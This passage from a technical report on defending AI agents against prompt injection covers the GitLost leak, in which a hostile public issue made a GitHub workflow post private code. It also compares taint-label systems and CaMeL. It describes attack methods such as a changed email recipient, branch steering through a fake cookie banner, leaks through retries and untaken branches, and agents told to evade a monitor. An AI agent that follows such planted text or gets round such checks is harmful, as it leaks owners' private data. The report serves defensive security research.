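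GitHub knew about the publication in advance, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub's AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Noma had proposed adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub hadn't done so when Levi published the findings. Kiteworks's *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* reports that GitHub updated its documentation afterwards and that Noma thinks the design flaw remains.

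On July 12, six days after the disclosure, GitHub also merged a setting that lets workflow authors opt out of default protections against moving private data to public places. Strict mode prevents a complete opt-out but allows exemptions for named tools. The change may not have been a response to GitLost, since it doesn't mention GitLost and GitHub had already promised controls based on whether a repository is public or private. The protections follow a rule that GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* states in terms of secrecy labels. GitHub also filters what the agent reads by how much it trusts the content's author. If the defaults work as described, they should stop a workflow like Noma's. They might also block the reply in the bug-fix task, where the agent has a legitimate reason to read private code before writing in public.

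Levi told SC Media, in *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, that defenses have to rely on isolation, staged review and scoped credentials instead of trying to filter out the injection. GitHub's design already had isolation and staged writes but lacked scoped credentials. If the agent's token had covered only the public repository, the agent would have followed the same hostile instructions but found nothing private to post.

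After GitLost, Kiteworks recommends keeping an agent's credentials in the operating system's credential store, which is how a product it sells works. Hiding the token would not have stopped the leak, since the agent did not need to see the token. Kiteworks' other recommendation, to give each task only the access it needs, fits the case better.

### Leaked credentials and the work of narrowing tokens

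According to *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026), Noma's demonstration exposed test files, and nobody had reported a confirmed attack of this kind on a real organization by September 2026. An attack might have gone unnoticed, but it would have left a public comment, which is easier to find than an upload to a private server.

Few sources count the credentials that agents have leaked. SC Media reports that in February 2026 GitHub fixed a flaw in Codespaces, its online development environment, that caused Copilot to leak GitHub tokens in response to hostile public issues. This confirms that token theft by prompt injection is practical, but not that it is common. GitHub (2026) had more than 20,000 secret-scanning alerts across 15,000 repositories, without separating those caused by agents from those caused by people. The number of alerts suggests that an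 agent with broad read access to a large company's code will find credentials that nobody meant to give it.

Surveys provide more evidence about how companies manage credentials than about leaks. Kiteworks cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which fewer than a quarter of organizations had formal policies for creating and removing AI identities, and more than 16% didn't track the creation of new ones. Only 12% were highly confident that they could prevent an attack through a non-human identity. That figure doesn't support Kiteworks's conclusion that about nine in ten security leaders admit they couldn't stop an attack like GitLost, because someone can lack high confidence and still have adequate controls.

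Narrow tokens take more work to manage. If a company manually created a separate 90-day token for each of 200 repositories, it would have to make about 811 renewals a year, compared with about four for a single broad token. A GitHub App automates the renewals, but someone has to set it up and protect its private key.

Developers may also need permission to use a safer token. GitHub user ekuris-repos points out in *Authenticate section omits fine-grained PAT public repository limitation and organization requirements* that a narrow personal token works with an organization's private repositories only after an administrator has enabled such tokens. A developer who doesn't want to wait might use GitHub's older type of token, which can cover every repository the developer can access.

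Convenient settings can hide an agent's broad access from reviewers. GitHub Agentic Workflows use a secret with a particular name to read from GitHub, even if the workflow file doesn't mention it. A reviewer would see an ordinary issue-sorting task in the file and might not realize that the agent can read other private repositories. Listing the allowed repositories in each workflow would make the limit visible and keep it in place if a colleague later added a broader token.

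Some tasks need access to several repositories. The team behind Aspire, a set of developer tools, uses an agentic workflow to turn merged product changes into proposed updates in a separate documentation repository, and subject experts review each proposal. This is safer than the arrangement in GitLost because the workflow starts from changes the team has already accepted, and a person reads the text before it is added to the documentation. A public bug tracker can't limit its input this way, so a company that lets an agent answer strangers there has more reason to limit the agent's token permissions.

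## Tracking where data came from

In GitLost, nothing in the wording of the agent's public comment showed that the text came from a private file. A system that had recorded the text's origin could have refused to post it. Information-flow control does this with software around the model that labels each piece of data, carries the label along as the agent uses the data, and checks the label before the agent acts.

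### Taint labels and how they combine

A taint label records how secret a piece of data is or how trustworthy its source is, and it follows the data wherever it goes. Most designs record both. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. The secrecy label limits where the data may go, and the trust label limits what it may influence.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more secret and the less trusted label. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, places current work on agents in a line that began with Denning's 1976 lattice model of secure information flow. A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a least restrictive label that covers both. Writing ⊔ for the combination, a stranger's web page and a private file give

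(public, untrusted) ⊔ (secret, trusted) = (secret, untrusted).

A secrecy label can also be a list of the people who may read the data. When data is combined, only people on both lists may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't entitled to the figures yet, has emailed to ask about them. A reply based on both messages may go only to Alex, so the system won't send it to Marco on its own. There is no attacker in this example, so labels can also prevent accidental leaks.

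A source is any place where data enters the system and gets its first label, such as a file or a GitHub issue. A destination check compares the labels on an action with the rules for the place it would affect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes two such checks. The secrecy check lets data go to a destination only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data. The trust check lets the agent take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the action. If the system uses only the secrecy check, a stranger can still manipulate the agent but can't make it leak labeled data. An agent with only the trust check can still share secrets, but only when no untrusted text has influenced the decision.

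Labels can only become more restrictive as data mixes, so a useful system also needs a way to relax them deliberately. Declassification makes secret data available to more readers, and endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted. A maintainer who reads a stranger's bug report and approves it for the agent has endorsed it. Each relaxation depends on a person's judgment or a rule, and an attacker will try to exploit mistakes in either.

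### The example task with labels

In the bug-fix task, the stranger's report is labeled (public, untrusted) and the cloud key is labeled (secret, trusted). If the agent reads both, its context, meaning everything in the prompt, becomes (secret, untrusted). Suppose only the company's operations team may read the key and the policy applies both checks.

| Next action | Secrecy check | Trust check |
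|---|---|---|
| Connect to the attacker's server | Refused | Refused |
| Reply on the public issue | Refused | Refused |
| Push a branch to the private repository | Refused, because developers outside operations can read it | Refused |
| Download a package from a public registry | Refused, because the request could contain the key | Refused if installing code counts as consequential |
| Edit a file inside the sandbox | Allowed, and the file takes the context's label | Allowed |

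The policy closes all four outbound channels no matter how the attacker words the report. The planted file stays in the sandbox because the agent can't push it.

A policy strict enough to stop the attacker also stops the agent from finishing its job, even when the agent follows no malicious instructions and has no reason to read the key. Once the agent has read the report and the private code, only the company's developers may read its context, and a stranger has influenced it. Pushing the branch then passes the secrecy check, because the same developers can read the private repository, but it fails the trust check, and posting the public reply fails both.

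### Over-tainting

Over-tainting is the main obstacle to using labels with language models. In an ordinary program, an analyst can often trace which inputs affect which outputs. In a model, any word of the prompt may influence any word of the response, so it is safest to assume that the response carries the combined label of the whole prompt. After the model reads one untrusted page, everything it does for the rest of the session is therefore labeled untrusted, including actions unrelated to that page.

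Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to an ordinary agent and ran it on AgentDojo. Without any attack, its success rate on the banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

Changing the order of work can help a little. An agent that posts "we are looking into this" before opening the private code passes the secrecy check, but it can't report anything it learns later. Costa and colleagues cite another approach, by Siddiqui and others, that identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because it was generated without the other messages.

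In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and colleagues (2026) address the opposite error, missing a real influence. Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for data that an agent has paraphrased, data that affected a decision, and data stored in memory and used in a later session. On 400 test scenarios, it detected flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions substantially better than FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system. NeuroTaint analyzes the record of a run afterwards, so it can help explain a leak but can't prevent one. A survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), calls for principled rules on when a system can safely relax a label, which suggests the question is unsettled.

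### What to put the label on

Designers can reduce over-tainting by labeling smaller units, though each choice has its own weakness.

| Unit | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Simple, and covers any mixing inside the model | One untrusted item can block all later work |
| Item, such as an issue or one field of an email | Software can remove or hide the item before the model reads it | A wrong label lets an attack through, and a label spreads to the session once the model reads the item |
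| Variable | The agent can pass data along without reading it | The agent can't easily act on content it hasn't seen |
| File or process | Covers scripts and other programs that the agent starts | One secret line marks a whole file, and a process that opens many files collects all their labels |

Microsoft and GitHub have added an experimental, opt-in session label to Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. GitHub's MCP server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds can't post in public on its own. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, isn't interrupted.

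In the bug-fix task, this would catch the leak, but the developer would have to decide whether to allow each public reply, including the harmless ones. That may be acceptable, since a single reply is short and the dialog can show that private data is involved. The labels are crude, because the company's own documentation counts as untrusted in a public repository, and a stranger's code counts as trusted once someone has copied it into a private one.

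### FIDES

FIDES labels variables as well as the session. It relies on two models, a planning model that chooses the actions and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but cannot act. CaMeL, a related design, also labels variables. If a user asks FIDES to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, it proceeds as follows:

1. The planning model calls the mail tool. FIDES compares the label of each returned field with the label of the session. It stores any field that would taint the session in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
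2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarize the variables. The summary goes into a new variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The planning model asks to send that variable to the colleague. FIDES inserts the text and checks the labels. The decision to send and the colleague's address came from the user, so both are trusted, and the policy can allow an untrusted message body.

A hostile email could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient.

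When the next step depends on the text's content, the planning model can either open the variable, which taints the session, or query the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as yes or no. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block free text. An attacker who controls one bit can mislead the agent but can't give it new instructions. Allowing restricted answers is riskier for secrets, because many answers together can reveal a whole secret. The 40-character key from the earlier example would fit into 240 yes-or-no answers, so a policy that declassifies such answers should also limit their number.

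Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack counts in the table exclude cases they judged, on inspection, not to be real successes. The other columns give the percentage of tasks that succeeded when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
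| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped the attacks in both agents, but FIDES completed more tasks on average. Across the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's task success from 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50% with them. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with checks on travel, where many tools needed only the secrecy check and no task failed that check. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's average advantage grew from 8 points to 16. Both models are now old, and many of the failures came from confused variable names or unnecessary tool calls, so a current model would probably do better.

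Other failures would remain even with a perfect model, because the policy causes them by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust check forbids. A coding agent that takes its test commands from an untrusted README would have the same problem.

The zero in the attack column depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labeled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack targets, so no attack could arrive through a mislabeled field. In practice, an operator doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. But the checks never interpret the text, so an attacker can't defeat them by rewording it, the way Levi defeated GitHub's guardrails. The guarantee covers data that the agent passes into an action, but not what an observer could infer from which actions the agent takes. The tests also left out the restricted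 answers, which the researchers found unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, but AgentDojo has no coding tasks.

### Tether

FIDES requires knowing what each tool reads and writes. That is possible for a mail tool but not for a shell command, which can run any script. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore works out what a command does from its system calls. Tether labels files, network addresses and the agent's context. It runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and holds its outgoing requests at a proxy. It then translates the system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. If every action passes, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

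Sistla and colleagues describe an agent that uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the report file now has the inventory's label. A list of permitted hosts or commands would allow both uploads or refuse both. Copying the inventory doesn't taint the agent's context, since the model never sees the contents, but printing it on the screen does. The agent can therefore move a sensitive file and then do other work.

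The policy and the monitor are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their test policy, for runs of any length. For example, data labeled secret never leaves the local network, and it never enters the agent's context if the run starts without such data. The proofs assume that Tether translates system calls into actions correctly, which the researchers could test but not prove. Early versions missed hard links, which give one file a second name. When the researchers told an agent to get around the monitor, 40% of its attacks succeeded at first, but none did against the third version.

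Tether was also tested on recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do realistic software work, sometimes with a harmful side task. It blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope, while a model that reviewed the same commands caught 91.6%. Tether also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of these, the agent had edited protected system files without being asked to, so blocking the run seems reasonable. Another 17 were cases of over-tainting. A command such as `grep -r` opens every file in a folder, so Tether has to treat the agent as having read any secret files there.

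The 344 runs within Tether's scope include no background processes or database queries, although Tether can block both outright. Tether also cannot detect attacks that depend on what the content means, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judging meaning. In the bug-fix task, Tether could block the push of a file containing the copied cloud key, but it would not detect a test script written to look for the key on a colleague's laptop.

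The false positive rate may also be higher on a new project, because the researchers refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. Since these were replays, the 4.7% doesn't measure how many tasks an agent would fail to finish. A live agent might have found another way to finish after being blocked, or got stuck. Sistla and colleagues say that strace, the tool they used to record system calls, slowed their experiments significantly, and they suggest replacing it with a faster one.

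### ActPlane

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster method, which tracks labels inside the Linux kernel. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session. The worst case was 8.4%, for compiling the Linux kernel with 100 rules.

ActPlane's labels name particular sources instead of levels of secrecy. A process that reads a project's `.env` file, which often contains passwords, gets that file's label and passes it on to the programs it starts and the files it writes. A rule can stop any process with that label from connecting to an outside address. Rules can also require one action before another, such as running the tests before a commit. The operator loads the safety rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add rules for itself but can't weaken the operator's. Unlike Tether, ActPlane has no machine-checked proofs.

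Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other systems, including a version of FIDES that works on tool calls, using 38 rules from real projects and 190 recorded coding sessions. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of sessions and FIDES in 48.9%. Most of the difference came from sessions in which the agent broke a rule indirectly, through a script or a harmless-looking command. FIDES checks only the tool call, so it almost never detected these violations. But ActPlane interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions that followed the rules. In 17 of these, the model that translated the project's written instructions into ActPlane rules had made the rules too broad. Many of the rules concern good development practice, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about leaks.

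A second test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that invite an agent to do something harmful, such as sending out credentials. Without ActPlane, the agent acted harmfully in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the 28 it missed involved chat messages or changes inside a web service, which its kernel rules couldn't catch. ActPlane could also miss a reply that leaks data on the public bug report, if the agent posts it through a connector that runs elsewhere.

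ActPlane may even make agents more useful. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and often a way to comply. On 21 coding tasks, the score for doing what the user asked was 9.9 points higher with ActPlane than without enforcement. The sample is small, though, and Zheng and colleagues chose tasks with at least one requirement that ActPlane could enforce.

A process in ActPlane never loses a label, so long sessions can become over-tainted. The suggested remedy is to start a fresh subprocess, which clears the inherited labels. But any key the model has read is still in its context, and the model could presumably write it into the new process's command. Tether's label on the agent's context would cover that case, but it would also block more legitimate work.

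### GitHub's filter by author

GitHub uses a much coarser form of trust label in its Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), on March 19, 2026 a minimum trust level replaced an earlier lockdown switch. The gateway between the agent and GitHub gives each issue, comment or pull request one of these levels and removes anything below the minimum before the model reads it:

- merged, for code and pull requests that are already part of the main branch;
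- approved, for content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, and for everything in private repositories;
- unapproved, for content from outside contributors, including first-time ones;
- none, for everyone else.

Removing items avoids over-tainting because the model never reads the untrusted text, but the agent then can't use that text. GitHub sets the default minimum to "approved" for public repositories and sets none for private ones. In the bug-fix task, the default would hide the stranger's report, so the attack would fail and the bug would stay unfixed. GitHub's example of an automated maintenance workflow lowers the minimum to "unapproved" so that the agent can see contributors' issues. Even that setting would exclude a reporter with no connection to the project.

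The company could lower the minimum to "none", but would then lose the protection. It would be better to have a maintainer read each report and add a label that raises it to "approved". The maintainer then has to notice anything suspicious, which is hard if the attacker has made the report look routine, as the researchers did in GitLost. It's unclear whether the filter was on in that demonstration, though Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow.

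The filter approves text based on who posted it, even if someone else wrote it. GitHub Next acknowledges that hostile comments from a maintainer's stolen account would still count as approved. So would a customer's email that a colleague pasted into a private issue. GitHub Next also says that the system tracks secrecy labels but doesn't yet use them to block leaks. By July 2026, GitHub had default protections against moving private data to public places, which suggests that it has since begun using the labels this way.

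There seem to be no published results from production use of any fine-grained system. Microsoft (2026) released FIDES in its Agent Framework in May as an experimental feature. The version in Copilot CLI covers only some of GitHub's tools, and Tether and ActPlane are research systems. GitHub's filter runs in production and logs every item it removes, so GitHub could measure how much useful content the filter hides, but no such figures appear to be public. A team that wants to try finer labels could first log the actions the policy would refuse, without blocking them, and count how many were legitimate.

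## The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

GitHub's author filter protects the agent by removing strangers' text, so the agent can't fix a bug that only a stranger has reported. The dual-LLM pattern lets a system use such text while hiding it from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL, a system built on this pattern, adds a plan written in advance, a label on every value and a check before every tool call.

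### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models, as FIDES also does. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The designer assumes an attacker may control the quarantined model at any moment. A third component, the controller, is ordinary software that runs the tools, calls both models and stores the results.

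Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. As in FIDES, the privileged model sees only variable names for the email and its summary, here `$VAR1` and `$VAR2`. It ends by writing "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen. An instruction in the email to delete all messages can't succeed, because the only model that reads it has no tools.

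The one exception is that the privileged model may see an answer once the controller has confirmed that it is one of a fixed set of categories. This resembles the restricted answers in FIDES.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A hostile summary could persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website. The pattern also treats whatever the user types or pastes as trusted, so it wouldn't have stopped the emailed prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

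### A changed recipient

Debenedetti and colleagues found another gap. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address and the name, fetch the document and send it.

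The quarantined model has to read the notes to extract the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can plant text that makes the model return a different address, and the controller then sends the document to the attacker. The attack changes a value that one step of the plan uses, without adding or changing any steps. Hiding the text behind a variable name doesn't prevent this, because the pattern has no rule about where the controller may use each variable.

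### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is Debenedetti and colleagues' answer to this gap. It handles a request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. Before any tool runs, it writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A purpose-built interpreter executes the program piece by piece and makes all the tool calls.
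3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like a function and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. These labels are the capabilities in CaMeL's name. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function. The policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

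In Bob's case, the address comes from the meeting notes, so its label marks the source as untrusted. A policy for sending email can require a trusted recipient, and otherwise the system can refuse or ask the user. As with FIDES, rewording the hostile text doesn't help the attacker.

Willison considered CaMeL the first credible defense he had seen that didn't rely on adding more AI. He also points out that it can help privacy, because the privileged model's provider receives only the user's request, while a smaller quarantined model could process the private data on the user's own machine. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and frequent approval requests can cause approval fatigue. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection.

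### Results on AgentDojo

The original evaluation of CaMeL used AgentDojo. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defenses, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. One of those defenses limited the available tools, another marked untrusted text, and the third repeated the user's request after the untrusted text.

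*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded against CaMeL in that evaluation. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, which the attacker had changed. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the quotation included the attacker's text.

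Garby and colleagues later found that CaMeL's policies can make it much less useful. They ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with the policies off and on. They also ran it under attack, but some of those runs didn't finish, so the totals differ.

| Policies | Model | Task success without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
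| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 of them, including six of the 16 banking tasks (again 37.5%). Since three models had the same success rate on banking, the policies probably limit success there more than the model does.

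With the policies off, the fixed plan stopped more than 99% of the attacks. This partly reflects the choice of attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so almost any fixed plan defeats the attack. AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed texts, whereas an attacker who knew about CaMeL would aim to change a value, as in Bob's case, and would probably succeed more often when the policies are off.

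### A plan for sorting issues

CaMeL suits coding tasks whose steps the planner can foresee. Suppose a developer asks an agent to label the new issues in the public repository and open a draft in the private one that summarizes the bugs. The privileged model could write this plan:

```python
issues = list_new_issues(repo="example/public-bugs")
notes = []
for issue in issues:
    kind = ask_quarantined(
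        f"Is this a bug, a request or a question? {issue.text}",
        answer_type=Literal["bug", "request", "question"],
    )
    add_label(issue=issue.number, label=kind)
    if kind == "bug":
        summary = ask_quarantined(
            f"Summarize this report in one sentence: {issue.text}",
            answer_type=str,
        )
        notes = notes + [summary]
open_draft(repo="example/product", title="New bugs", body=notes)
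```

The policy for `add_label` can accept an untrusted label if it is one of the three permitted words. The policy for `open_draft` can require that the repository's name come from the developer and that everyone who can read the repository is also allowed to read the notes. Both calls pass, because the issues are public and the developer named the repository.

A stranger's hostile report can get the wrong label and add a misleading sentence to the draft. It can't affect how the quarantined model treats the other reports, because each call contains only one report. The plan never reads the source code or any file on the developer's machine, so the report can't reach the cloud key.

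The draft may still contain hostile text. If a coding agent later reads it as an instruction, the attack can start again. Willison warned about this kind of chaining in 2023 and advised treating all output from the quarantined model as contaminated, however many steps later it appears.

### Where the bug fix stalls

To fix a bug, a developer runs a test, reads the error and decides what to do next. The error may point to a function that nobody suspected, a missing package or a mistake in the test itself. CaMeL's privileged model has to write all the steps before the first test runs, and it never sees the output. Its plan for the bug-fix task might begin like this:

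```python
report = read_issue(repo="example/public-bugs", number=812)
query = ask_quarantined(f"What should we search for? {report}", answer_type=str)
files = search_code(repo="example/product", query=query)
patch = ask_quarantined(f"Fix this bug. {report} {files}", answer_type=str)
result = run_tests(patch=patch)
# The right next step depends on the result.
```

The privileged model could write a branch for every possible result, but the number of branches grows quickly. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, the agent ran six test commands. If each result could lead to any of three next steps, a complete plan would need 3⁶ = 729 branches.

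The plan could instead show each test result to the quarantined model, ask for a better patch and repeat. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the restricted language excludes arbitrary `while` loops, so the plan would need a fixed limit, such as ten attempts. This might work for a bug that needs changes in only a few known files. But the quarantined model has read the stranger's report, so the stranger can influence the patch. Running the tests also runs the patch, so CaMeL would make exactly the planned tool calls and one of them would run the attacker's code. A policy against running untrusted code would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from testing its fix.

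The privileged model could also write a plan so general that untrusted text can select any tool. This happened in Garby and colleagues' tests when a user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file. The plan was a loop with a branch for every kind of instruction, and with the policies off, CaMeL carried out an attacker's instruction. Such a plan is fixed in advance but offers little more protection than an ordinary agent.

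Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same problem outside coding. Most task failures in their evaluation of CaMeL happened because the model had committed to a plan before seeing the data. The model also needed a description of each tool's output format, since it had to write code to process output it couldn't inspect. Operators can supply these descriptions for a fixed set of tools, but the format of a test suite's output varies from project to project.

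The loss of flexibility is deliberate. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose patterns limit agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Open-ended debugging is close to such a task.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL provides two guarantees, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define separately. The first, control-flow integrity, is that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a branch. The second is that every tool call satisfies the operator's policies. Control-flow integrity alone would not protect Bob's document, because the attacker changes only the recipient, not the plan.

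Both promises depend on assumptions:

- The user's request, the system prompt and the tool descriptions contain no hostile text.
- Each source has the right label, and the interpreter carries labels correctly through every operation.
- The policies cover every tool that could release data.
- Each tool does only what its description says. A shell command that runs a stranger's code breaks this assumption.

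CaMeL's security doesn't depend on either model resisting prompt injection, but CaMeL doesn't guarantee correct results. A hostile bug report could lead the quarantined model to write a patch with a backdoor, and the patch could pass every policy on who may read which data.

### A leak through a branch not taken

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't always carry labels correctly. One of the leaks involves code the program skips.

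Suppose a program can read a secret bank balance and has two public variables, A and B, both set to "yes". If the balance is high, the program changes A to "no". If A is still "yes", it changes B to "no". At the end, it sends an email only if B is "yes".

| | High balance | Low balance |
|---|---|---|
| A | "No", labeled secret | "Yes", labeled public |
| B | "Yes", labeled public | "No", labeled public |
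| Email | Sent | Not sent |

The email reveals whether the balance is high, but B's label is public in both cases. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would change B. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so it doesn't record that B depends on the secret. Researchers have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

An outsider who can only plant text in a bug report would find this hard to exploit, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the report. The model would have to write such code by accident or be under the outsider's control. The flaw also affects trust labels, so a value can depend on the outsider's text and still be labeled trusted. An ordinary program could easily contain such a value, but the outsider could only choose among values the privileged model had written.

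CaMeL's retry loop can also leak secrets. When a plan fails, code outside the interpreter requests another one without tracking labels. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and enough attempts could reveal a whole key. CaMeL censors the error messages it returns to the privileged model, but without a formal guarantee.

Garby and colleagues found a simpler bug that may matter more in practice. When an untrusted value was inserted into a piece of text, the system treated the resulting text as trusted. Many plans build text this way, including the plan for sorting issues.

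Their repairs are part of LLMbda, a small programming language for agents:

- LLMbda stops the program before a secret can affect a public record. In the bank example, a similar rule would stop the program when it tried to change A.
- The retry loop runs inside the language, so its errors carry labels too. The agent first practices on made-up data, where errors reveal nothing private, and uses real data only once the plan works.
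- Every operation combines the labels of its inputs. The researchers proved in Lean that the rules prevent secrets from affecting public results, except through whether a program finishes.

The main theorem compares two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets. Language models answer partly at random, so it compares the probabilities *p* and *q* of each public result *x*. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities *f*₁ and *f*₂, then

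½ Σₓ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)| ≤ (*f*₁ + *f*₂) / 2.

If both runs always finish, their public results have identical probability distributions and so reveal nothing about the secret. A run counts as unfinished if a policy stops it. If the two runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, the distance between the distributions is at most 0.03. The theorem applies to every program in the language, including code a model has just generated, but operators still have to label their sources correctly and put checks on their tools.

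Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies on. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its planner may endorse untrusted values. The planner endorses them before it receives any real data, and the guarantee about secrets still holds, but an endorsed value can pass a check that would otherwise stop an attack.

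Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both by changing a file that the user had told the agent to follow when making a payment. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack, but its task success rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. These differences are uncertain because the samples are small, with margins of error of about 20 percentage points.

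### Agents that operate a screen

In January 2026, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for many possible situations in advance. In their method, NOVA, the plan first calls a quarantined vision model to describe the screen. It then checks whether a predicted condition holds, such as a cookie banner being visible, and follows the branch written for that result.

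These plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run didn't use.

Foerster and colleagues tested NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. They report that it retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defense. With NOVA, Claude completed 28.4% of them on the first attempt and 56.9% within five attempts.

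They also report an improvement of up to 19% for a small open-source model, from 24.4% to 29%. The model had three attempts for the 29% figure but apparently only one for the 24.4% figure. Of the tasks that OSWorld can grade automatically, the model completed 15% on the first attempt with NOVA and, by my calculation, 17.7% without it.

The plan prevents an attacker from adding new actions, but the attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner got the agent to click through to an attacker's website. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second vision model, but attacks got past both checks. CaMeL's policies are difficult to apply here because the effect of a click, such as logging in or deleting a file, depends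 on what is on the screen. Shell commands pose a similar problem.

NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planning model at every step, used 29.6 times as many. Over five attempts, the CaMeL version completed 65% of a set of 60 tasks, and the FIDES version completed 66.7%.

### Checking the whole plan before it starts

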